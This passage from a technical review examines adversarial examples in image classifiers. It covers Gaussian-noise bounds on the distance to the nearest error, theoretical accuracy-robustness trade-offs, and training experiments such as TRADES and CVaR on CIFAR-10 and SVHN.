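*The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues, 2026) suggests that attacks can become easier even as average error falls. The researchers took three image collections and shrank every picture to four sizes, from 64 to 400 pixels a side. They trained 192 networks, each on a single size, and measured the smallest change that fooled each network on 90% of the images it had classified correctly. For the most robust network at each size, the mean squared change per pixel value fell as the pictures got larger, by a factor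 of about 6 for photographs of food and more than 20 for AI-generated pictures. Taking square roots, the typical change to a pixel became about 2.4 and at least 4.5 times smaller, respectively. The networks for larger pictures also typically had higher clean accuracy.

Theorems like the one about spheres can't explain this. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues estimated that each class takes up a tiny part of the space of possible images, and a smaller part as resolution rises. With their estimates, a well-known theorem gives a negative lower bound on the probability of an adversarial example, so it guarantees nothing. They leave open whether the cause is the geometry of the data or the design of the networks. *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (2025) gives some reason to suspect the design, since it concerns networks with random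 weights, which haven't been trained on any data.

### From errors in noise to the nearest error

An experimenter who adds noise to a photograph knows the distribution of the noise exactly, whereas nobody can write down the distribution of photographs. Gilmer, Ford and colleagues used the known noise distribution to work out how close to an image the nearest error should be, given how often a model misclassifies noisy copies of that image.

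Take a correctly classified image and add to each pixel value an independent random amount from a bell curve with standard deviation s. This is Gaussian noise. Let m be the share of noisy copies that the model misreads, assuming that noise never changes the correct label. Suppose also that the boundary between right and wrong answers is flat, and let d be its straight-line distance from the image. Only the part of the noise that points directly at the boundary matters, because moving parallel to a flat surface never crosses it. That part is a single number from the same bell curve, so it is larger than d with probability Φ(−d/s). Setting this probability equal to m gives

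d = −s · Φ⁻¹(m)

A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values. If s is 0.1 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1 and the model misreads 1% of noisy copies, then d = 0.1 × 2.33, or about 0.23. The noise has a typical length of s√n = 0.1 × 55.4, or about 5.5. So there is an error about 24 times closer to the image than a typical noisy copy, but random changes almost never hit it. With only three pixel values, the typical noise length would be 0.17, which is shorter than the distance to the error. As in the weighted sum of Goodfellow and colleagues, the gap comes from the number of pixel values, not from any strange feature of the network.

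The distance grows very slowly as the error rate falls:

| Share of noisy copies misread (s = 0.1) | Distance to the nearest error |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 0.13 |
| 1 in 100 | 0.23 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.31 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.43 |
| 3 in 10 million | 0.50 |

Even 0.50 is a short distance, since the usual budget of 8/255 for each pixel value allows changes of length up to 1.74. Current models also make far more than 3 errors in 10 million. Gilmer, Ford and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network on noise of size 0.1 and tested it on the same noise. For about 40% of the test images, it still misclassified at least one noisy copy in 1,000. If this calculation is roughly right, reducing average error in noise is worthwhile but will not be enough to withstand an attacker any time soon.

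### What the isoperimetric inequality adds

A neural network's boundary need not be flat, but the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality holds for errors arranged in any shape. If a model misreads a share m of the noisy copies, and m is below one half, then at least half of the noisy copies lie within −s · Φ⁻¹(m) of an error. This bound equals the median distance for a flat boundary, so no other arrangement with the same error rate can keep errors further from the median noisy copy.

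However, the inequality measures distance from the noisy copies, while benchmarks attack clean images. A model could be right about everything within a distance of 5 from a clean photograph and still misread 1% of the noisy copies, all of them further out. Half of the noisy copies would then have an error within 0.23, as the inequality requires, but an attacker starting from the clean photograph would have to move at least 5. The theorem therefore proves that errors in noise imply adversarial examples near noisy images. For clean images, the link depends on the boundary being roughly flat, which only measurements can show.

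### How well the formula fits real networks

Gilmer, Ford and colleagues tested three networks on CIFAR-10 (an ordinary one, one trained on noisy images and the adversarially trained model of Mądry and colleagues) and two on ImageNet (an ordinary one and one trained on noisy images). For each test image, they found the noise level at which the network misread 1% of noisy copies, then used PGD to search for the nearest error. Most of the distances they measured were close to those predicted for a flat boundary. The adversarially trained network departed most from the prediction, with errors somewhat further away than expected. The measured distances are upper limits, since PGD can miss the nearest error. The plots show medians for groups of 50 images, which hides some of the variation between images.

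The formula fits only roughly for two images in the paper. For a CIFAR-10 image with noise of size 0.04, the network labelled 0.21% of noisy copies "frog". The formula then predicts an error at a distance of 0.11, and the attack found one at 0.159. The paper prints the predicted distance as 0.081, which would match an error rate of 2.1%. For an ImageNet photograph of a panda with noise of size 0.08, the network labelled 0.1% of noisy copies as a miniature poodle. The formula predicts an error at 0.246, and the attack found one at 0.189.

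An attack that could aim for any wrong label found an error much closer to the panda, reaching the label "indri", a kind of lemur, at a distance of only 0.024. If the boundary at that distance were flat, the network would label about 38% of noisy copies "indri". So either the network did very badly on noisy copies of this panda, or the boundary there is curved. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues show slices through one network's boundary near a single image, and the slices range from flat to sharply curved depending on their direction.

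The distances from noisy copies fitted better, and for all five networks they were already close to the largest that the isoperimetric inequality allows. Gilmer, Ford and colleagues concluded that adversarial training on CIFAR-10 had helped mainly by reducing errors in noise. This is good evidence that the two research programmes overlap, but it doesn't show which to fund. Adversarial training increased the distance to the nearest error more than training on noise did, but it improved tolerance of noise less.

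### Noise as a test for defences

Several published ImageNet defences alter the image before it reaches the network, for example by compressing it, resizing it at random or reducing the number of brightness levels. Other researchers had already shown that these defences only hid the gradient that attacks follow. Gilmer, Ford and colleagues tested them on images with Gaussian noise and found no improvement in accuracy. The defences' inventors could have found the problem with the same test.

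But a defence that works can also fail the noise test. On MNIST, the adversarially trained model of Mądry and colleagues had withstood attacks up to the size it was trained to resist, yet it handled noise worse than an ordinary network. With noise of size 0.3, its accuracy was 78.2%, compared with 96.9% for the ordinary network. The model seems to have learned to round each pixel to black or white, which removes small changes, so its decision boundary is far from flat. MNIST digits are already nearly black and white, but rounding would destroy much of the information in a colour photograph. Failing the noise test is therefore a good reason to suspect a defence on CIFAR-10 or ImageNet, but a weaker one on simpler images.

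Researchers can use noise to show that a defence is weak, but they still need attacks or proofs to show that it is strong, because very low error rates are hard to measure. To observe an error rate of 3 in 10 million, a researcher would need tens of millions of noisy copies of every image. With a thousand copies of each, a model whose nearest error is at a distance of 0.4 looks about the same as one whose nearest error is at 0.5.

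### Errors on drawn curves

If adversarial examples are just ordinary errors that happen to be nearby, the two should look alike. Kindermans and Staats (2022), in *When adversarial examples are excusable*, compared them on Squiggles, a dataset of images of curves. The classifier has to decide whether each curve crosses itself. A program draws every curve from a list of numbers, so it can also compute the correct label and generate as many images as needed. Researchers can measure how difficult an image is by how little those numbers have to change to flip the correct label.

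Kindermans and Staats trained a network on 66 million curves, about 55 times the size of the ImageNet training set, that reached 98.75% accuracy. Its ordinary errors were mostly on hard cases. By their measure, 53% of the misclassified curves were very close to the true boundary between crossing and not crossing, compared with 6% of all curves. When an attacker could change the pixels by a total length of 0.15, which is very hard to see, accuracy fell to 12.86%. The attack worked on easy and hard curves alike, and many of the resulting errors were obvious to a person.

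When the attacker could change only the numbers that define the curve, so that every altered image was still a genuine drawing, accuracy never fell below 94.8%, which means over 90% fewer attacks succeeded. The remaining errors were mostly on curves that people also find ambiguous. Nearly all of the adversarial examples were therefore images that the drawing program would never produce, and testing on clean images can't reveal such errors, however many images are used.

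This is strong evidence against relying on clean accuracy, but it fits the noise theory fairly well. Kindermans and Staats also trained a network on curves with Gaussian noise of size 0.08, and it was 92.84% accurate under the same pixel attack. Its remaining errors were again mostly on hard curves. When noisy images count as part of the task, ordinary and adversarial errors look much more alike, as Gilmer, Ford and colleagues would expect.

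Noise training worked far less well on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet than on Squiggles, which lacks several of the difficulties of natural images. Photographs can have more than one reasonable label, nobody can generate 66 million perfectly labelled ones, and it is often unclear whether an altered photograph is still realistic. When Kindermans and Staats doubled the height and width of the drawings, clean accuracy rose to 99.59%, but the network without noise training became easier to fool. The noise-trained network had 88.52% accuracy under an attack with the same strength per pixel, slightly lower than on the small drawings. They do not expect noise training to scale indefinitely, because the space around realistic images grows so quickly with the number of pixels.

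### The inputs a network calls a cat

Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, also attribute adversarial examples to high dimensions, but instead of the network's error rate, they study the set of all inputs that it assigns to a given label with more than 90% confidence. To sample this set, they start from random noise and follow the gradient until confidence in the label passes that threshold. For an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, the resulting images still look like noise to a person.

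They then estimated that the samples for this network vary in about 3,060 of the 3,072 possible independent directions. The same measure gives about 10 for real photographs with one label. If the inputs that a network classifies as "cat" extend in almost every direction, any picture of a dog is likely to be close to one of them. The network had 94.78% clean accuracy and 0% worst-case accuracy, which is a clear counterexample to the idea that low average error is enough.

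Across 18 CIFAR-10 networks, those with higher worst-case accuracy had sets of confidently classified images that varied in fewer directions. For the most robust networks, with worst-case accuracy of around 71%, the sets varied in about 250 directions, and a few images sampled from them looked like recognisable horses, dogs and deer. Salvatore and colleagues conclude that robustness requires shrinking these sets to roughly the human scale. This target would differ from both clean accuracy and accuracy in noise.

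The supporting theory so far predicts the direction of the effect but not its size. In the simplified model, each set is an ellipsoid, and the expected squared distance to it from a random point falls from about 500 to about 50 as the ellipsoid fills more dimensions. A squared distance of 50 is a distance of about 7, whereas successful attacks on ordinary CIFAR-10 networks need a distance of less than 1. Nobody had trained any of the 18 networks specifically to shrink these sets, so the correlation can't show whether smaller sets make a network robust or are just a side effect of adversarial training.

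## Proofs about whether worst-case robustness must cost accuracy or data

Adversarial training lowered the clean accuracy of Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network by about eight percentage points. If such a loss is unavoidable for robust classifiers, putting the worst case first means permanently accepting more everyday errors. But the loss may come from having too few training images or from a flaw in how networks learn, in which case research could remove it. Theorists have found support for all three explanations, mostly by inventing problems simple enough to solve exactly. How much their proofs matter depends on how closely those problems resemble classifying photographs.

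### One reliable feature and many weak ones

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, constructed a problem in which worst-case robustness lowers accuracy no matter how much training data is available. Each input is a list of numbers, called features, and its label is +1 or −1. The first feature equals the label 95% of the time and has the opposite sign otherwise. Each of the other d features is the label times a small number η, plus Gaussian noise with standard deviation 1.

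If d = 10,000 and η = 0.03, one weak feature has the same sign as the label only 51.2% of the time. But the average of all 10,000 is centred on 0.03 times the label with a standard deviation of only 1/√10,000, or 0.01, so noise must shift it by three standard deviations to flip its sign. A classifier that uses only this average is therefore right 99.87% of the time, compared with 95% for one that uses only the first feature.

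Suppose an attacker can change every feature by up to 0.06, twice η. When the label is +1, the attacker subtracts 0.06 from each weak feature. Their average moves from about 0.03 to about −0.03, and the accuracy of the classifier that uses this average falls from 99.87% to 0.13%. The first feature is always +1 or −1, so a change of 0.06 can't flip its sign, and the classifier that uses it alone still gets 95%.

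No clever combination of the features avoids the problem. Tsipras and colleagues proved that a classifier with a clean error rate of δ has a worst-case accuracy of at most

(0.95 / 0.05) · δ = 19δ

A classifier with 99% clean accuracy can have at most 19% worst-case accuracy, and one with 96% can have at most 76%. In 5% of inputs, the first feature is wrong and contradicts the weak ones. A classifier with 99% clean accuracy can err on at most a fifth of these, so it must follow the weak features in at least four out of five such contradictions. An attacker can shift the weak features of a normal input until it looks exactly like one of these contradictions. The classifier then follows the weak features just as often, but now they are wrong. More training data wouldn't help, because the limit applies even to someone who knows the distribution perfectly.

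In this problem, improving clean accuracy beyond 95% makes the classifier easier to attack, which counts against a plan to perfect ordinary accuracy first. The weak features are also a model of the brittle but useful patterns that Ilyas and colleagues later described in photographs. The proof assumes that the attacker is strong enough to make one class's weak features look like the other's, and that the classifier must withstand every allowed change. Robey and colleagues report that the loss of accuracy disappears in high dimensions if the classifier only has to withstand most changes.

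### Errors near the boundary

Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, divided worst-case error into two parts:

worst-case error = ordinary error + boundary error

Boundary error is the share of images that a classifier labels correctly but that lie within the perturbation budget of its decision boundary. The CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues has an ordinary error of 12.7% and a boundary error of 41.5%, measured with the twenty-step attack. Correcting every ordinary error and making those images robust would raise worst-case accuracy to only 58.5%, unless the boundary also moved away from the images counted in the boundary error.

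The formula only splits the error into two parts. It doesn't show that reducing one part must increase the other. To show such a trade-off, Zhang and colleagues gave an artificial example. They divided a line into stripes as wide as the attacker's budget, with labels alternating from stripe to stripe. A classifier that learns the stripes perfectly has no ordinary error, but an attacker can push any point into a neighbouring stripe, so its worst-case error is 100%. A classifier that always answers "positive" is wrong half the time, with or without an attacker.

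This is less alarming than it looks, because the attacker's change in the striped example moves the point to a place where the other label is correct. The usual reason for keeping the budget small on photographs is to prevent this.

Zhang and colleagues also built a training method, TRADES, that lets the researcher choose how much accuracy to give up. Its loss adds the ordinary loss on the clean image to a penalty, which is the largest difference an attack can find between the network's output for the image and for an altered copy. A larger weight on the penalty pushes the boundary further from the images. These are their results for a fairly small network on CIFAR-10:

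| Weight on the penalty | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under a 20-step attack |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91.3% | 26.5% |
| 1 | 87.0% | 44.7% |
| 5 | 81.7% | 50.6% |

As the weight rises, each gain in robustness comes with a larger loss of clean accuracy. By Goodfellow's break-even formula, going from a weight of 0.1 to 1 improves overall accuracy if attackers supply more than about 19% of the inputs. Going from 1 to 5 improves it only if they supply more than about 47%. On MNIST, by contrast, raising the weight from 0.1 to 5 lowered clean accuracy by only a quarter of a point and raised accuracy under attack by more than four points. The trade-off therefore varies a lot with the dataset, which makes it hard to treat as a general law.

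### A shortage of examples

A robust classifier might be as accurate as an ordinary one but need more examples to learn. Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, proved that this happens in a problem where each class is a round cloud of points in d dimensions, one centred at θ and the other at −θ. Each coordinate of θ is about 1 in size, and the noise in each coordinate has a standard deviation σ that can be as large as a constant times d^(1/4).

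A single labelled example is enough to learn a classifier with at most 1% clean error. But achieving 1% worst-case error with a fixed budget ε requires a number of examples roughly proportional to ε²√d.

The square root comes from the way small errors add up. A simple learning method flips the sign of every example labelled −1 and averages all n examples to estimate θ. To label a new point, it multiplies the point by this estimate coordinate by coordinate, adds the products and takes the sign of the total. Each coordinate of the estimate is off by about σ/√n. As in the weighted sum of Goodfellow and colleagues, these errors mostly cancel on an ordinary point, but an attacker can make them add up. That shifts the total by about εdσ/√n, while the correct total is only about d. The classifier withstands the attack if n is larger than about ε²σ², which is ε²√d when σ is near d^(1/4).

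A cleverer algorithm wouldn't do much better. Schmidt and colleagues proved that with fewer than about ε²√d / log d labelled examples, any method's worst-case accuracy is close to 50% or lower, and always giving the same answer would achieve 50%. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so √d is about 55. For a colour photograph 224 pixels square, √d is about 388. These figures illustrate how fast the requirement grows, but they don't predict how many photographs a real network needs, because neighbouring pixels in a photograph are closely related, whereas the noise in this problem is independent in every coordinate.

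Whether robustness requires more data also depends on the kind of data. Schmidt and colleagues analysed a second problem, in which every feature is either +1 or −1. Rounding each feature to the nearer value undoes any change smaller than 1, so one example is again enough for both kinds of accuracy. Adding a rounding step to networks for MNIST, where most pixels are nearly black or white, greatly reduced the number of images they needed, but it made no significant difference on CIFAR-10.

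In their main experiments, Schmidt and colleagues trained networks on random subsets of MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN, then attacked them with twenty steps of PGD. On all three datasets, reaching a given accuracy under attack took many more training images than reaching the same accuracy on clean images. SVHN is the most informative because, with its extra set, it is by far the largest. On SVHN, clean accuracy levelled off well before accuracy under attack did. CIFAR-10 was too small to show any levelling off, but a large adversarially trained network fitted its training images almost perfectly even under attack and got only 47% on attacked test images, so the resistance it learned on the training images did not carry over to new ones.

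### Filling the shortage without labels

Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019) proved in *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness* that, in the two-cloud problem, the additional examples needed for robustness can all be unlabelled. The learner needs only as many labels as it would for good clean accuracy, which matters because labelled images are expensive. Unlabelled examples help because a robust classifier mainly has to give the same answer for an image and its altered copies, which can be checked without knowing the right answer.

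They then tried this on images with a method called robust self-training. It first trains an ordinary network on the labelled images and uses that network to guess labels for the unlabelled ones. It then trains a second network on all the images with the TRADES loss. For CIFAR-10, they took 500,000 pictures from 80 Million Tiny Images, the much larger collection from which CIFAR-10 came. They used a classifier to select pictures that seemed to belong to the ten classes, and left out any too similar to a test image. For SVHN, they used the dataset's extra images with the labels removed.

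| Dataset and budget | Training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | TRADES, labelled images only | 84.9% | 55.4% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Robust self-training with 500,000 unlabelled images | 89.7% | 62.5% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Ordinary self-training with the same unlabelled images | 96.4% | 0% |
| SVHN, 4/255 | Robust training, 73,000 labelled images | 94.7% | 75.3% |
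| SVHN, 4/255 | Robust self-training with 531,000 unlabelled images | 97.1% | 86.0% |
| SVHN, 4/255 | Robust training with those images labelled | 97.5% | 86.4% |

On both datasets, extra images improved both clean accuracy and accuracy under attack, so at least part of the apparent conflict between them came from a lack of data. On SVHN, the true labels added less than half a point to either accuracy. *Are Labels Required for Improving Adversarial Robustness?* (2019), from about the same time, reports a similar result on CIFAR-10, where unlabelled images gave over 95% of the improvement that labelled ones did.

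Training on the same half a million images for ordinary accuracy alone produced an excellent classifier with no resistance to attack, which is the zero in the table. With robust training, the first 100,000 unlabelled images gave roughly half the benefit of all 500,000, and even with all of them the network failed on more than a third of attacked images. These experiments predate AutoAttack, so the true worst-case accuracy is probably somewhat lower.

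### How far apart the classes are

Data can help only if a robust and accurate classifier exists. In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) looked for evidence of one by measuring how close differently labelled images are to each other. They defined the distance between two images as the largest difference in any pixel value, which is also how the usual budget measures changes. If two images are more than twice the budget apart, attackers starting from each can never produce the same image.

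Twice the usual budget is 16 brightness levels out of 255. Converted to the same scale, the smallest distances that Yang and colleagues found were:

| Dataset | Between two training images with different labels | Between a test image and a training image with a different label |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 54 levels | 56 levels |
| SVHN | 24 levels | 28 levels |

For SVHN they left out three bad training images, including a duplicated picture with conflicting labels.

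With gaps this wide, a classifier that no allowed change can fool is possible. It finds the nearest member of any class to a picture and chooses that member's class. An unaltered CIFAR-10 cat is at distance 0 from the cats and at least 54 from everything else. After an attack of 8 levels, it is at most 8 from the cats and at least 46 from the rest, so the answer stays "cat". Yang and colleagues proved the general version and concluded that the trade-off "is not inherent" but results from current training methods.

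I think that goes too far, because building the classifier in the proof requires knowing every cat that anyone might photograph.

With only the training images, the classifier becomes a rule that compares raw pixels, and by that measure a new photograph of a dog may well be closer to a training image of a cat than to any training image of a dog. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they measured particular image datasets, not the full range of possible images.

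Wide gaps between the images in a collection show that a classifier could be robust on that collection, perhaps by memorising it, but not that one can be both robust and accurate on new images. In a sample of 50,000 inputs from the problem of Tsipras and colleagues, each with 10,000 weak features, any two inputs will almost certainly differ by more than 3 in at least one feature, because there are so many noisy features to compare. The gap only needs to be twice the attacker's budget, or 0.12, so the sample is about 25 times more separated than necessary. Yet a classifier with 99% clean accuracy on new inputs from this problem can't have worst-case accuracy above 19%.

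Human vision is a better reason to expect such a classifier, since people seem to be both accurate and robust. They read the altered pictures correctly because the budget is small enough that they hardly notice the change. Tsipras and colleagues anticipated this argument, replying that people do worse than networks on some benchmarks, possibly because networks use brittle patterns that people ignore. If so, human vision shows that robustness is compatible with good accuracy, though it may still rule out the last few percentage points.

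### What goes wrong in training

The experiments of Yang and colleagues are stronger evidence against current training methods than their proof is. Their adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network classified 99.8% of clean training images correctly but only 83.5% of clean test images. Under a ten-step attack, its training accuracy exceeded its test accuracy by about 50 points. They then added dropout, an old technique that randomly switches off parts of the network during training so that it doesn't depend too heavily on any of them. On SVHN, with a moderate penalty weight, dropout raised the clean accuracy of TRADES from 91.9% to 94.1% and its accuracy under attack from 54.4% to 62.4%. An ordinary network with dropout had 96.7% clean accuracy, so adding dropout to TRADES closed nearly half of the gap in clean accuracy between them without any new images.

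Adversarial training can hurt clean accuracy. This is surprising because it adds altered copies of the training images with correct labels, and correct information should help. In *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy*, Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues (2020) used a problem small enough to work out by hand to explain how the added data can do harm.

Suppose the right answer is always a weighted sum of three inputs, with weights (1, 0, 2). The learner sees one training point, (0, 0, 1), whose answer is 2. Many sets of weights fit this point, and the learner picks the smallest, (0, 0, 2). Only the first weight is wrong, by 1. The learner then sees a second point, (1, 1, 0), whose answer is 1. The smallest weights that fit both points are (0.5, 0.5, 2). The error in the first weight has fallen to 0.5, but the second weight, which was correct before, is now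 also off by 0.5.

Whether this matters depends on how much each input varies in ordinary use. If the variance is 1 for the first input and 10 for the second, adding the extra point raises the average squared error from 1 to 0.25 + 2.5 = 2.75, even though the point is correct. With enough varied data to determine all three weights, the extra point would no longer increase the error.

On this account the loss of clean accuracy is temporary. Consistent with this, Raghunathan and colleagues found that the gap between ordinary and adversarial training on CIFAR-10 narrowed as they used more labelled images. But in earlier experiments by Tsipras and colleagues, adversarial training sometimes helped clean accuracy when images were scarce, especially on MNIST, and began to hurt it as the training set grew. CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images are too few to show how large the gap would eventually be.

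Raghunathan and colleagues proved that, for weighted sums like the one above, robust self-training with unlimited unlabelled data never does worse on ordinary inputs than ordinary training. On CIFAR-10, they combined it with the adversarial training of Mądry and colleagues and got 91.8% clean accuracy and 58.5% under attack, up from 87.3% and 45.8%. Ordinary training gets 95.2% clean accuracy, but the fairer comparison is with ordinary self-training on the same extra images, which gets 96.4%. Using eleven times as many images therefore shrank the gap in clean accuracy from 7.9 points to 4.6. Training on the worst of ten random rotations and small shifts slightly raised clean accuracy, from 94.6% to 95.0%, so in that case there was no loss for unlabelled data to reduce.

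More recently, Wang (2026), in *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword*, traced part of the conflict to the network's final layer. This layer usually scores each class by multiplying the network's internal features by a set of weights. Wang compared it with one that scores each class by the straight-line distance from the features to the centre of that class. His analysis suggests that, with many features, a small change in them nearly always alters the usual score by a larger proportion than the distance-based score. On CIFAR-10, without adversarial training, the distance-based network stayed accurate under very small attacks that made the usual network's accuracy collapse, but it was worse at telling similar classes apart.

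This is a plausible contributing cause, but far from a proof that accuracy and robustness must conflict. A large proportional change in one score doesn't change the label unless it changes which score is highest. Choosing the nearest centre also divides the feature space with flat boundaries, as the usual layer does, so some of the difference probably comes from the features each network learns.

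### Consequences for the order of research

If worst-case robustness must reduce accuracy, no order of research will remove that loss, and the choice of classifier depends on Goodfellow's break-even calculation. Yang and colleagues expect that many designers would then give up robustness, since a self-driving car encounters far more ordinary street signs than altered ones. The arguments that the loss is unavoidable rely on invented distributions, and nobody has shown that CIFAR-10 or SVHN behaves like them at a perturbation budget of 8/255.

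A shortage of data would be better news, because both camps want more images. They would still have to decide what to train for, as the network with 96.4% clean accuracy and no robustness shows. A defect in training would be the strongest reason to work on the worst case now, because people who train only for ordinary accuracy would have no reason to notice it. The gains from unlabelled images and dropout suggest that data and training each account for part of the loss on these two datasets. The remaining 4.6 points on CIFAR-10 could have any of the three causes.

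## Training experiments with random and worst-case noise on CIFAR-10 and SVHN

If classifiers lose clean accuracy because they have to withstand every allowed change, a weaker requirement might recover some of it. Several groups have used CIFAR-10 and SVHN to compare training methods that fall between average-case and worst-case risk. In these experiments, random noise means an independent random change to every pixel value, which most of the tests keep within 8/255, the usual limit for an attacker. The results show how well training against random changes protects a network from deliberate ones, and vice versa.

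### Objectives between the average and the worst case

Training on random noise lowers the average loss over many random changes δ, whereas adversarial training lowers the largest loss. Rice, Bair and colleagues (2021), in *Robustness Between the Worst and Average Case*, connected the two with a single adjustable number q. As Robey and colleagues describe it, the objective is

E over images [ ( E over random δ [ L(x + δ, y)^q ] )^(1/q) ]

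With q = 1, this is the average loss. As q rises, the largest losses count for more, until only the largest matters. Suppose 999 out of 1,000 equally likely changes to an image give a loss of 0.1 and the other gives a loss of 10. The inner part of the formula is then 0.11 for q = 1, 5.0 for q = 10 and 9.3 for q = 100.

Robey and colleagues object that the inner part is hard to compute during training, and that q has no clear meaning. Nobody can tell from "q = 100" how many changes a network will withstand. They replace q with a tolerance ρ, the share of random changes that the classifier is allowed to get wrong. If h(x) is the label that the classifier gives to x, the aim is to minimise the share of images for which

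P over random δ [ h(x + δ) ≠ y ] > ρ

With ρ = 0.01, an image counts as an error only if more than 1% of random changes make the classifier mislabel it. An image that is mislabeled under one change in a thousand would pass, although an attacker could use that change to fool the classifier. Even ρ = 0 is slightly weaker than the worst case, because it ignores errors that a random change has zero probability of hitting.

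### Training on the tail of the losses

This objective is hard to train on directly, because an image either passes or fails and a small adjustment to the weights usually changes nothing. Robey and colleagues first restate it in terms of the loss. For each image, they look for the cutoff that the loss exceeds on at most a share ρ of random changes. That cutoff is still difficult to minimise, so they borrow a substitute from finance called conditional value-at-risk, or CVaR, which is the average loss over the worst share ρ of changes. It can never be lower than the cutoff, so pushing it down limits the cutoff too. It also has a convenient formula:

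CVaR = min over α of ( α + E[ max(L − α, 0) ] / ρ )

In the example with 1,000 changes and ρ = 0.01, the cutoff is 0.1, because the one bad change is rare enough to ignore. The worst 1% is ten changes, one with a loss of 10 and nine with a loss of 0.1, so the CVaR is 1.09. The substitute is therefore still affected by a rare bad change that the original objective leaves out.

The training algorithm keeps a value of α for each image in a batch and works as follows:

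1. Draw M random changes within the budget and compute the loss on each altered copy of the image.
2. Find the share s of copies whose loss is at least α, and replace α with α − η(1 − s/ρ), where η is a step size. This raises α if s is above ρ and lowers it if s is below ρ.
3. Repeat the first two steps T times, with new random changes each time.
4. Update the network's weights to reduce the loss on the copies above α, ignoring the others.

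Unlike PGD, the algorithm never uses gradients to look for a harmful change. It waits for one to turn up at random.

Robey and colleagues used 20 copies and a step size of 1, which is too coarse for a small ρ. With ρ = 0.01, a single copy above α makes up 5% of the sample, so α rises by 4. If no copy is above α, it drops by 1. The researchers suspected that training was unstable for small ρ, and were surprised to find that larger values of ρ tended to give better results against random noise.

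ρ was chosen by trial from a list of values from 0.01 to 4, but it represents a share, which can't exceed 1. With ρ above 1, the term 1 − s/ρ is always positive, so α only falls. Once α is below all the losses, the method amounts to ordinary training on random noise with 20 copies of each image. The main advantage of ρ over q was its clear meaning, and some of that is lost in practice.

### Random changes in many dimensions

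Robey and colleagues also proved that, in a simple problem, the accuracy lost by making a classifier withstand nearly all random changes falls to zero as the number of dimensions d grows. The classes have centres at μ and −μ, as in the two-cloud problem of Schmidt and colleagues, but here the standard deviation is 1 in every direction. The allowed changes fill a ball of radius ε, which is smaller than the distance from either centre to the midpoint between them. For each value of ρ, they derived the best linear classifier, one with a flat boundary.

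A worst-case attacker can push every point a full distance ε towards the boundary. If the classifier may fail on a share ρ of random changes, the effect is the same as a push of only about

ε · Φ⁻¹(1 − ρ) / √d

As in the earlier calculations with noise, only one of the d directions leads to the boundary. For any fixed ρ above zero, the push approaches zero as d grows. The gap between the best clean accuracy and the best accuracy under this looser test also approaches zero, but it remains when ρ = 0.

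Take d = 3,072, as for a CIFAR-10 image, with equally common classes, centres 2 units from the boundary and ε = 1:

| Requirement | Best accuracy |
|---|---|
| Correct on the unaltered point | 97.7% |
| Correct on 99% of random changes | 97.5% |
| Correct on all but one in a million random changes | 97.2% |
| Correct on every change | 84.1% |

The theorem gives only limited support to probabilistic training, because the same linear classifier is best in all four rows when the classes are equally common. Training only for clean accuracy would find that classifier. In this case, then, the theorem describes how hard each test is, and a better training method has no loss of clean accuracy to avoid. Robey and colleagues prove a similar advantage in the number of training examples, but only for specially constructed problems.

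### Results on the two datasets

Robey and colleagues used ResNet-18, a common 18-layer image network, for their experiments on CIFAR-10 and SVHN. They measured accuracy under random noise on 100 copies of each test image with random noise added, and estimated worst-case accuracy with projected gradient descent (PGD). DALE is another adversarial training method from the same group.

| Dataset | Training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under random noise | Images correct on at least 99% of random changes | Accuracy under PGD |
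|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Ordinary | 94.38% | 91.31% | 79.17% | 1.25% |
| CIFAR-10 | Random noise | 94.21% | 91.15% | 79.19% | 1.08% |
| CIFAR-10 | Rice and colleagues' method | 85.07% | 84.41% | 74.76% | 3.24% |
| CIFAR-10 | PGD | 84.38% | 84.15% | 82.32% | 47.07% |
| CIFAR-10 | DALE | 84.83% | 84.69% | 82.90% | 50.02% |
| CIFAR-10 | CVaR | 93.82% | 93.77% | 88.55% | 0.71% |
| SVHN | Ordinary | 94.44% | 94.28% | 89.42% | 2.72% |
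| SVHN | Random noise | 94.69% | 94.43% | 89.92% | 2.08% |
| SVHN | Rice and colleagues' method | 90.32% | 90.55% | 86.12% | 18.30% |
| SVHN | PGD | 91.19% | 91.29% | 83.82% | 44.89% |
| SVHN | DALE | 93.85% | 93.72% | 89.19% | 51.98% |
| SVHN | CVaR | 95.00% | 94.81% | 91.74% | 3.11% |

CVaR training had the best results under random noise on both datasets, with little or no loss of clean accuracy. But it gave essentially no protection against adversarial attacks, and on CIFAR-10 its accuracy under PGD was even lower than that of ordinary training. Robey and colleagues also found that smaller values of ρ raised accuracy under attack and lowered clean accuracy, so the method can be adjusted towards the worst case, although the networks in the table are firmly at the average-case end.

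Rice and colleagues' method did badly in this comparison, especially on CIFAR-10, where it lowered clean accuracy about as much as adversarial training did but gave hardly any of the protection. However, the researchers who ran the comparison had a competing method, and they tried only three values of q, though these covered the range that Rice and colleagues had used.

The column for 99% of changes is also less precise than its decimals make it look. With 100 random copies, an image whose true failure rate is 2% still has about a 40% chance of passing.

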